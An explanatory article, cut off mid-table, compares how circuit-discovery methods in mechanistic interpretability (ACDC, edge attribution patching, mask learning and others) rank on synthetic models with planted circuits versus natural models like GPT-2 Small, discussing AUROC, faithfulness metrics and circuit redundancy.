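# Do rankings of circuit-discovery methods on synthetic models predict their performance on natural models?

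## Circuits, the methods that look for them, and models with known circuits

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks in terms of their internal parts. It aims to find a circuit, the part of a trained model that carries out a given task. Circuit-discovery methods search for circuits by scoring or selecting pieces of the model, and there are now enough methods that people need a way to choose between them.

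Researchers can test a circuit-discovery method on synthetic or natural models. A synthetic model is a small network built around a circuit the researchers chose, so they can check whether the method's answer is correct. A natural model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, is trained on data with no circuit imposed. Natural models are the ones people want to understand, but nobody has a known correct circuit to check a method's answer against. It therefore matters whether the methods that do best on synthetic models also do best on natural ones.

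### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it compares a query vector with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of those positions' value vectors. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately.

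Each component takes its input from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The input to a head in a late layer is thus a sum, with one term for the token itself and one for every head and MLP in earlier layers. This lets researchers draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later one that takes in its output, whether or not their layers are adjacent. Each edge stands for one term in a sum, which an experimenter can change while leaving the other terms alone. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has that many only if each head's query, key and value inputs get their own edges.

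A circuit is a subgraph of this graph whose nodes and edges together carry out the task. Researchers choose how fine-grained the nodes are. A node can be a whole layer, a head, a head at one token position, or a single neuron.

### The indirect object identification task

The field's most popular example is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the task is to name the indirect object, "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

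A model can solve the task by listing the names so far, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that fit these steps. Duplicate-token heads signal that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) keep later heads from attending to "John". Name-mover heads, close to the output, then attend to "Mary" and copy it. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and uses about 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position.

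Two of the other classes make the search harder to automate. Negative name-mover heads make the right answer less likely. Backup name-mover heads do little until an experimenter knocks out the regular name movers, and then they start copying the name instead. Removing a component can therefore change the circuit that the experiment was supposed to measure.

IOI remains in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier circuit work to compare with.

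### Ablation and counterfactual inputs

Most circuit discovery is based on ablation. The experimenter replaces a component's activation (the vector it outputs on a given input) with something uninformative, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the output changes.

Researchers can replace a component's activation with zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a kind of constant. They used the mean over a reference set of sentences instead. A third option is the activation that the same component has on a counterfactual input, a second text that resembles the original except in the fact the task depends on. For example, the IOI data in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), pairs a sentence about Nick and John in which Nick offers someone a nail with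 a sentence in which Bob offers it. No name occurs twice in the second sentence, so it has no right answer. Copying activations from the second sentence removes the information about which name occurred twice and leaves most of the other information in place. Researchers usually call this activation patching.

Counterfactual values have the advantage that the component actually takes them on some input, whereas a zero or a mean may be unlike anything the model ever produces. But the choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the counterfactual input only replaces one name with a random one, the method finds the circuit for preferring the right name to a random name, which is a different task.

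Ablating an edge is a narrower intervention than ablating a node. To ablate the edge from component *u* to component *v*, the experimenter feeds *v* the replacement version of *u*'s output while every other component still gets the original. To run a circuit on its own, the experimenter ablates all the edges outside it at once.

### Methods that look for circuits

The most direct method is exact activation patching of edges (EActP), which ablates one edge at a time and records the change in a chosen metric *m*, such as the logit difference. Each edge is restored before the next is ablated, so the method measures the true effect of each edge taken alone. This takes roughly one forward pass (one run of the model) per edge. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that would take more than a week, and among natural models they ran EActP only on GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the two smallest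 of their four. EActP can also miss edges that compensate for each other, because removing either one changes *m* little, and both can look dispensable even though removing the pair would severely hurt performance on the task.

Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC (Conmy et al.), also performs real interventions. It starts from the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tests deleting each incoming edge in turn by replacing the edge's activation with a counterfactual one, while keeping all earlier deletions in place. It then compares the output with that of the intact model using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the deletion raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2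 Small has to finish "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC is slow because it makes its decisions one after another. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC often took hours to find a circuit, even when restricted to whole attention heads. The order of the deletions can also change the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one case.

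Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy built the edge version, edge attribution patching or EAP, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). For an edge from *u* to *v*, the estimated effect is

$$
\text{effect}(u \to v) \;\approx\; (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},
$$

where $a_u$ is the output of *u* on the original input, $a'_u$ its output on the counterfactual input, and the derivative is the slope of the metric with respect to the input of *v*, taken on the original input. In words: how far the signal would move, times how steeply the metric responds to it. A single backward pass, the same calculation that supplies gradients in training, yields the slopes for every edge together. The whole job therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025)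 counts it, however many edges the model has. EAP then keeps the *k* edges whose scores are largest in absolute value. Node attribution patching, NAP, does the same for nodes, using the slope with respect to the node's own output.

The estimate is a linear approximation at the original activation, so it is inaccurate when the metric is nonlinear between the original and counterfactual activations. KL divergence is an extreme case. It is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been ablated, so its gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy avoided this problem by using task-specific metrics.

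Integrated gradients soften the problem by measuring the slope at several points along the way and averaging:

$$
(a - a')\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\,a' + \frac{z}{Z}(a - a')}
$$

Here *Z* is the number of steps; Mueller and colleagues used five. The two variants of EAP-IG differ in what they blend. EAP-IG-activations blends the internal activations and must do so separately for each layer, so the number of passes it needs grows with *Z* times the number of layers. EAP-IG-inputs blends only the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the bottom of the model), and the network computes everything above them as usual, so the number of passes grows with *Z* alone. With 12 layers and five steps, EAP-IG-activations needs about 60 passes and EAP-IG-inputs about five.

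Learned-mask methods find circuits by training a mask while the model's weights stay frozen. The mask gives each component or edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its genuine activation passes through. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible towards zero. Subnetwork Probing (SP), which learns a mask over components, was designed to find linguistic information in a model's hidden states. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits by changing the objective to KL divergence and blending towards counterfactual activations instead of zeros. Edge Pruning and an edgewise version of SP learn masks over edges.

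Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) gives each edge a probability θ of belonging to the circuit. On most training steps it sets the edge fully on or fully off, but with probability θ(1 − θ), which is highest when θ is 0.5, it draws a value in between. Masks have a clear advantage over scoring edges one at a time because they are trained on many edges together. They also need a lot of memory. UGS did not fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU for the larger models that Mueller and colleagues tried, even with one example at a time.

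Information flow routes (IFR) does not intervene on the model. It runs the model normally and compares the vector that *u* outputs with the whole input vector of *v*. If the two are close, IFR counts the edge as important, and it scales the scores so that those of all edges into a node sum to one. It needs no counterfactual input or metric. However, closeness is only indirect evidence of importance, because a component can make up most of the input to *v* without *v* using it, and IFR would still score that edge highly.

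Most of these methods give each edge or node a score, and researchers usually turn the scores into a circuit by taking the top *n*. This fails for IFR because of how its scores are scaled, so Mueller and colleagues grew the circuit outward from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that connected to what they already had.

### Compiling a program into weights

One way to get a model with a known circuit is to write the circuit first. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. Some operations act on each position separately, as an MLP does, and others gather information across positions, as an attention head does. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) introduced a compiler, also called Tracr, that translates a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that executes it, without any training.

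One program that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC computes the fraction of tokens up to each position that are the letter x. Given a, x, b, x, it should return 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. An MLP marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. An attention head then averages the marks by attending equally to all positions up to the current one. The compiler puts these components in the model, so whoever compiles the program knows which components compute the result and which edges carry it.

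Lindner and colleagues list expressivity, efficiency and realism as limitations, and they expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way. Compiled models are also unusual internally, with most of their weights exactly zero.

### Training a network around a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *INTERPBENCH* to provide models with known circuits whose weights come from gradient descent. They use a compiled model (the high-level model) as a template and train a new transformer (the low-level model) to do the same task with the same internal layout. The trained transformer is a planted-circuit model. Compiled models and planted-circuit models together make up the synthetic models. Before training, they fix an alignment, which assigns each component of the template to components in the same layer of the new transformer. The new transformer has up to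 four heads per layer, while the template usually has one or two, so some heads are left over and should end up outside the circuit.

The training relies on interchange interventions, which are the activation patching described above under another name. Write IntInv(*M*, *b*, *s*, *V*) for the output of model *M* on a base input *b* when component *V* has the activation it would have on a source input *s*. The first loss comes from an earlier technique, Interchange Intervention Training or IIT:

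$$
L_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\Big)
$$

Here $M^H$ is the template, $M^L$ is the transformer being trained, $V^H$ is a component of the template, and $\Pi(V^H)$ is the transformer components aligned with it. The loss is small when patching $V^H$ in the template has the same effect on the output as patching $\Pi(V^H)$ in the transformer, so training pushes the aligned components to play the same role as $V^H$.

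But IIT leaves the other parts unconstrained. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the danger with a template that computes 3*x* + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose, for example, that the aligned node computes 3*x* + 2, the two spare nodes compute *x* and −*x*, and the output is the sum of all three. The spare nodes cancel, so the output is always right, even when the aligned node is patched during training, and IIT has no error to correct. But patching only one of the spare nodes will change the output. A circuit-discovery method that flagged that node would be correct about the network but would be scored as wrong against the answer key.

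The remedy is a second intervention loss, the strictness loss, which gives Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) its name:

$$
L_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\Big)
$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct output for *b*, and $V^L$ is a component aligned with nothing in the template. Patching such a component should leave the answer unchanged, so the loss penalises any change. In the 3*x* + 2 example, this forces the two spare nodes to stop varying with *x*. A third term, the behaviour loss, compares the network's output without any intervention to the correct output.

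For each pair of inputs, training takes three gradient steps, one per loss. The first step patches a randomly chosen aligned component, the second patches a randomly chosen non-aligned one, and the third runs the network without patching. Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main models until it passed both intervention tests on every validation example. Of the 86 models in the full collection, 85 follow RASP programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit with a duplicate-token step, an inhibition step and a name-moving step. The IOI model has 6 layers with 4 heads each, and each step of the circuit occupies an entire layer. Mueller and colleagues trained their own version at the same size for their benchmark, and the training took 70 hours on one GPU.

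The strictness loss reduces how much components outside the intended circuit affect the output. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks with its weight set to zero, patching those components often changed the output. With the loss switched on, patching a component inside the circuit of the planted IOI model spoiled the answer in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the component, while patching one outside the circuit did so in at most 0.1%.

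However, based on Gupta and colleagues' evidence, I would argue that the known circuits hold under counterfactual and mean ablation but are less reliable under zero ablation. The strictness loss penalizes a component outside the circuit if variation in its activation across inputs changes the output, but it doesn't penalize a component that contributes the same constant to every input. Replacing such a component's activation with its mean does no harm, but replacing it with zero can change the output. In one of the 16 main models, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers distrust zero ablation.

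### No answer key for the models of interest

When a model has a planted or compiled circuit, researchers can score a method directly by how well its ranking of edges separates circuit edges from the rest. The usual metric is AUROC, the chance that a random circuit edge ranks above a random non-circuit edge.

For natural models, the closest thing to an answer key is a circuit that people found by hand. Hsu and colleagues, who used three of these circuits, call them an "imperfect reference standard". One example is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Gupta and colleagues patched the model's components one at a time on 10,000 IOI sentences and found that some heads outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first layer's MLP changed the answer in 99.9% of cases, but the circuit omits this MLP because Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit, studied only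 attention heads. They also reported that the circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

So researchers who work on natural models mostly measure faithfulness instead, which is the share of the model's task behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. Faithfulness differs from agreement with a known circuit, and a method could in principle score well on one and be mediocre on the other. Only a comparison of the same methods on both kinds of model can show whether the two measures rank the methods in the same order.

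## What a score means on each kind of model

Researchers usually score methods by recovery (agreement with the known circuit) on synthetic models and by faithfulness on natural ones. A method's rank could therefore differ between the two kinds of model because of the measure alone.

### Recovery

Recovery uses the scores that a method gives to all the edges, before anyone has decided how large the circuit should be. Let $C^*$ be the edges of the known circuit, $E$ all the edges in the model, and $s_e$ the score of edge $e$. Then

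$$
\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|C^*|\,|E \setminus C^*|}\sum_{e \in C^*}\ \sum_{e' \notin C^*}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_e > s_{e'}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_e = s_{e'}]\Big).
$$

If every circuit edge is paired with every non-circuit edge, the area under the ROC curve is the share of pairs in which the circuit edge has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The curve plots the share of circuit edges included against the share of non-circuit edges included as the cutoff for inclusion falls.

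Only the order of the scores matters, but the researcher has to choose whether to rank edges by signed score or by absolute value. In a signed ranking, an edge with a large negative score, meaning that it pushes against the right answer, comes last.

AUROC can also make a method look better than it is, because circuits are small. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on models with planted circuits, which contained a median of 5.7% of the model's edges. In a model with 1,000 edges, that share would be 57 circuit edges, leaving 943 others. An AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the average circuit edge ranks below 5% of those others, or about 47 wrong edges, which is nearly as many as there are edges in the circuit.

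This happened with Graph Circuit Learning, a method that Tan and colleagues built by training a neural network on the known circuits of other models. Its median AUROC on 16 test cases was 0.946. But when it could keep no more edges than the true circuit has, only 53% of the edges it kept were correct in the median case, and it found 46% of the circuit. They therefore also report average precision. For each circuit edge in the ranking, they calculate what share of the edges down to and including it belong to the circuit, then average those shares. Wrong edges near the top lower average precision much more than they lower AUROC.

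### Faithfulness

Faithfulness applies to one circuit at a time. Mueller and colleagues define it in MIB as

$$
f(C, N; m) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.
$$

Here $m$ is the task metric, a logit difference. Its value is $m(N)$ for the intact model, $m(C)$ when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ when everything is ablated. If the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, 3.3 with only the circuit left, and 0.5 with everything ablated, the faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.8.

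Faithfulness can exceed 1. For example, an IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small that leaves out the negative name-mover heads can have a larger logit difference than the whole model.

A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so a single value says little about a method unless the circuit's size is fixed. Mueller and colleagues therefore build circuits of many sizes from the same scores and integrate over *k*, the share of the model's edges in the circuit:

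$$
\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk.
$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and lower is better. If faithfulness never exceeds 1, the two scores add up to 1, so either one determines the other. If it does exceed 1, they can rank circuits differently. A faithfulness of 1.5 raises CPR by more than a perfect imitation of the model would, but it adds as much to CMD as a faithfulness of 0.5.

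CPR is suited to finding the parts of the model that help with the task, while CMD is suited to finding all the parts that affect it, including those that hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues construct the circuits differently for each metric, taking the edges with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. A method can do well on one metric and badly on the other. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, node attribution patching with integrated gradients had the best CPR of any method they ran and one of the worst CMDs.

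Researchers can't test circuits of every size, so they test ten, with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, and join the results with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule). This gives the ten circuits very unequal weights in the score. The circuit with half of the edges has 40% of the total weight, and the full model has another 25%. The five smallest circuits, with up to 2% of the edges, together have 3.4%.

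Most circuits that people want to study are in that small group. ACDC's circuit for the Greater-Than task, for example, had 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. A method could find excellent circuits of that size and barely improve its CPR or CMD score.

The weights also explain the scores of random circuits. If a random circuit does nothing for the task until it includes the whole model, its faithfulness is 0 at 50% of the edges and 1 at 100%, and the area under the straight line between those points is 0.25. Mueller and colleagues got a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 for random circuits in GPT-2 Small, so 0.25 should be treated as the zero point for CPR.

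### Counting edges when a method selects nodes

Some methods select nodes or single neurons instead of edges, so Mueller and colleagues need a common unit of size. They use the weighted edge count:

$$
|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}
$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of neurons in component *u*, where a neuron is one dimension of the component's output vector, and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and a quarter of its neurons count as a quarter of those edges. Dividing the count by the number of edges in the model gives the circuit's size as a share of the model's edges.

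This means that including a single node can add many edges to the circuit. Of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges, 409 leave each head in the first layer, so including one such head adds 1.3% of the edges, which exceeds the limit for the four smallest circuits. To avoid empty circuits, Mueller and colleagues ran node attribution patching on single neurons. Even so, part of the gap between node and edge methods on natural models may come from this way of counting, because it includes edges that a node method cannot leave out.

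### Ten edges and two methods

Recovery and faithfulness can rank two methods in opposite orders on the same model. For example, a model might have ten edges, of which A, B and C form the true circuit. A and B carry the same signal to a component, and C carries that component's output onward. The model can perform the task if it has C and at least one of A and B, so A and B are redundant with each other.

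A mask-learning method looks for a small set of edges that preserves the output, so keeping both A and B is unnecessary. Suppose it scores C at 0.9, A at 0.8, B at 0, one wrong edge at 0.1 and the other six at 0. Its two-edge circuit {A, C} is fully faithful. AUROC compares each of the three correct edges with each of the seven wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. C and A outscore all seven wrong edges. B scores below one and ties with the other six, and each tie counts as half a point, so B gets 3 points out of 7. The AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81, and it falls short of 1 only because the method dropped an edge that the task doesn't need.

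Suppose another method scores A at 0.9, B at 0.8, a wrong edge at 0.7, C at 0.6 and everything else at 0. It has found the whole circuit with one mistake, and its AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95. But its circuits do nothing until they have four edges, because C ranks fourth.

| | Edge AUROC | Smallest circuit that works | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-learning method | 0.81 | 2 edges | 0.15 | 0.85 |
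| Other method | 0.95 | 4 edges | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The CMD and CPR here use MIB's ten circuit sizes, rounded down to whole edges. The second method ranks first by AUROC and last by CMD and CPR. If it ranked A, B and C in the top three places, correcting its one mistake, its AUROC would be a perfect 1. But its two-edge circuit would still be {A, B}, which does nothing, and its CMD would still be 0.35.

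In a larger model, a single misplaced edge barely affects AUROC. For example, a model might have 1,000 edges and a circuit of 20, all of them necessary. If a method ranks 19 of those first, then 40 wrong edges, then the last circuit edge, its AUROC is 0.998, but any circuit built from fewer than the top 60 edges in its ranking has a faithfulness of zero.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of redundancy an OR gate, meaning that any one input is enough. The paper describes circuits as combinations of OR gates, AND gates (which need all their inputs) and ADDER gates (where each input contributes separately). It proves that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. A method that looks for the smallest faithful circuit should therefore miss part of any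 circuit that contains an OR gate.

How much of an OR gate a method misses depends on how the method works. Chen and colleagues argue that greedy searches such as ACDC find one edge of the gate, because once the search has deleted the first edge, deleting the other makes the model fail the task. Mask learning also finds some of the edges. Attribution patching finds none, because neither edge has an effect while the other is in place. On the ten-edge model, it would give only C a score above zero, for an AUROC of 0.67, and its circuit would not work until A or B was included by chance.

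If the experimenter instead starts from the counterfactual input and restores original activations one at a time, any single edge of an OR gate is enough to restore the signal, so the method finds all of the gate's edges. But it misses AND gates, where restoring one edge has no effect. Chen and colleagues suggest running both directions. In GPT-2 Small, the combined procedure found circuits whose removal did more damage to the task, which suggests that it had picked up redundant edges that the usual procedure misses. The faithfulness of the circuits hardly changed. This limits faithfulness as a measure, because a method's score barely improves when it starts finding the missing half of every OR gate.

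### Models on which researchers have measured both

Planted-circuit models allow a direct check because one can both compare a proposed circuit with the known one and ablate everything outside it. Tan and colleagues report AUROC, average precision, CMD and CPR on the same 16 cases. The scores below are means for the five established methods they reran. Subnetwork Probing is the mask-learning method. AUROC is computed over every available cutoff.

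| Method | Edge AUROC | Average precision | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 0.581 | 0.043 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 0.615 | 0.054 | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.168 | 0.831 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.847 | 0.509 | 0.047 | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.819 | 0.352 | 0.138 | 0.861 |

ACDC and EAP-IG are in the top three on every measure, but edge-wise Subnetwork Probing rises from fourth on AUROC to second on CMD, while EAP falls from third to last. The rank correlation between AUROC and CMD is 0.5. Between average precision and CMD, it is 0.6 for these five methods and 0.71 for all eight that Tan and colleagues tested. These correlations are rough because, with so few methods, swapping two in a ranking can change them a good deal.

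The pattern makes sense given what each method optimises. Subnetwork Probing trains its mask to preserve the model's behaviour, while Graph Circuit Learning trains on known circuits. Graph Circuit Learning and the edge-wise version of Subnetwork Probing have similar average precision (0.489 and 0.509) but very different CMD (0.179 and 0.047). Tan and colleagues point out that a subgraph can preserve the behaviour without containing the known circuit's edges, and they treat the two measures as complementary.

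In every row of the table, CMD and CPR add up to 0.999, the width of the range from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. This can only happen if faithfulness almost never rises above 1, so CMD and CPR are effectively a single measure on these planted-circuit models. They are separate measures on natural models, where CPR went as high as 3.2 in MIB. Agreement between them on planted circuits is therefore no evidence that they will agree elsewhere. One possible reason for the difference is that the planted circuits contain nothing like GPT-2's negative heads.

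AUROC depends on how researchers compute it. MIB draws the ROC curve through only ten points, one for each circuit size, and Tan and colleagues use this version for their main results. When they used every distinct score as a cutoff instead, the ranking changed. EAP-IG had the highest median with ten points, but ACDC had the highest with all cutoffs, at 0.979. With ten points, ACDC had scored below Graph Circuit Learning's 0.946. Tan and colleagues' adaptation of PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks, fell from 0.950 with ten points to 0.887 with all cutoffs.

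The ten-edge model shows how this can happen. At MIB's sizes, the mask-learning method produces circuits of one, two, five and ten edges, and the circuits at smaller sizes are empty. Its five-edge circuit contains C, A, the wrong edge that scores 0.1, and two of the seven edges tied at zero. The ten-point AUROC is 0.95 if B is one of those two and 0.76 if it isn't. The exact AUROC is 0.81, and all three values come from the same edge scores.

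But using every cutoff isn't clearly fairer. Tan and colleagues ran ACDC and Subnetwork Probing at 16 settings each and took one point from each setting, so those curves have at most 16 points plus the two ends, while EAP's curve has one point for each distinct score. This probably explains some of Subnetwork Probing's low AUROC in the table. In the ten-point version, its edge-wise variant scored about the same as Graph Circuit Learning.

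### Whether a natural model has one circuit to find

AUROC assumes there is one correct circuit. The strictness loss is meant to make this true of planted-circuit models. Nothing enforces it in natural models, where some evidence suggests it's false.

The cleanest evidence comes from networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR (exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They tested every circuit they could make by deleting nodes and edges, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They also interpreted each circuit as a set of logic gates, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that fit its activations.

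As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid combinations of circuit and interpretation rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

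Some of this multiplicity is trivial, because the test for a perfect circuit ignores size, so a circuit with one harmless edge added counts as a new circuit. Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also say that their networks differ drastically from language models and that the problem may not carry over, but they think that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should show why.

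No one can list all the circuits in GPT-2 Small, but it is possible to measure how much the discovered circuit varies with reasonable choices of method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint, did this for the IOI task. It varied the discovery objective, ablation type, counterfactual inputs, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed, taking every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and 3,218 of these circuits were distinct. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges (edges in both divided by edges in either).

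The 4% figure overstates the disagreement because the circuits had very different sizes. About a third had only 10 edges and another third had thousands. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 5,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.2%, even though the two do not conflict. Mahale found that, among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones agreed more often than random ones about which part of the model performs the task, so they were not arbitrary.

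Even when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only on whether the early, middle or late layers dominated, 27% of pairs differed. The study covers one model and one task, but it suggests that competent people working independently would not converge on a single IOI circuit for GPT-2 Small.

Scores vary partly because studies measure different things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two ablated in the same way. The studies differed in whether they ablated nodes, edges or paths, what they replaced activations with, which token positions they intervened on, and whether they removed the signal from outside the circuit or restored it inside. The last choice matters because restoring activations inside the circuit lets the original signal pass through edges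 outside it. Miller and colleagues tested three published circuits and found that faithfulness scores were very sensitive to such choices. They conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform, and so which circuit is best.

On that view, a natural model may have a best circuit for a given ablation, metric and size, but no best circuit in general. Redundancy makes even this doubtful, because when components A and B do the same job, the circuits {A, C} and {B, C} are equally small and equally faithful. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran each method on GPT-2 Small with 30 random seeds. For Edge Pruning on IOI at 1,000 edges, two circuits from the usual procedure differed by about 90 edges more, on average, than two from the combined procedure. The excess was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Chen and colleagues trace this to which edge of an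 OR gate a method keeps. That depends on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in Edge Pruning. EAP's circuits hardly vary, which they attribute to its leaving out both edges every time.

On a natural model, scoring methods against one reference circuit would therefore unfairly penalize a method that found a different but equally good circuit. Faithfulness avoids this problem because {A, C} and {B, C} get the same score. But faithfulness scores can't be used to distinguish a method that found the whole mechanism from one that found only a part that works on its own.

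### What a mismatch could owe to the measure

If methods rank differently by AUROC on synthetic models than by CMD on natural models, the difference could come from the measures rather than the models. When Tan and colleagues kept the models fixed and changed only the measure, the rank correlation was only between 0.5 and 0.7. A correlation of 0.5 between the synthetic and natural rankings is therefore about what one might see if the kind of model made no difference. A correlation near zero or below would be harder to attribute to the measure, although with five to eight methods even that could be chance.

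Some shifts in rank are predictable from the measures. A mask-learning method should do better on faithfulness than on recovery when the known circuit has redundant edges. A method that finds most of the circuit but ranks one essential edge too low should do better on recovery. Node methods are at a disadvantage when circuit size is measured by weighted edge count. These effects don't depend on whether the model's weights came from a compiler, constrained training or training on ordinary text.

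To isolate the effect of the model, researchers would have to use the same measure on synthetic and natural models. CMD and CPR work on both, but AUROC requires an answer key, which natural models don't have. Mueller and colleagues report only AUROC for their planted IOI model and only CMD and CPR for the natural ones, so the measure always changes along with the model.

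## Studies that ranked the same methods on both kinds of model

A synthetic ranking can be useful even if it doesn't fully match the natural one. Comparing all the methods requires the whole order to be the same on both kinds of model, and a rank correlation measures how close it is. Choosing a method for Llama only requires that the method ranked first on synthetic models also does well on Llama. Checking whether a modified method beats the original only requires that those two methods rank in the same order on both kinds of model.

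A ranking can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if the same method ranks first out of ten on both kinds of model but the other nine are in random order, the expected rank correlation is only 0.27.

### Ten methods on one planted model and four natural ones

Mueller and colleagues published the most useful data for this comparison. They scored ten methods on the IOI task, using AUROC on their planted model and CMD and CPR on natural models, so the task stays the same while the model and the measure change. They added the planted model so that they could also use AUROC to check whether a method had found the whole circuit, which they could not do on natural models. They do not report a correlation between the two rankings, but readers can calculate one from their scores.

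Three of the ten methods are versions of EAP that differ only in the replacement activation used during discovery. One uses counterfactual activations, one uses mean activations, and one uses an "optimal" ablation, which replaces each component's activation with a fixed vector tuned by gradient descent to harm the model's predictions as little as possible. The researchers then measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuits using counterfactual ablation for all ten methods.

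| Method | Planted IOI model, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, IOI, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
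| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
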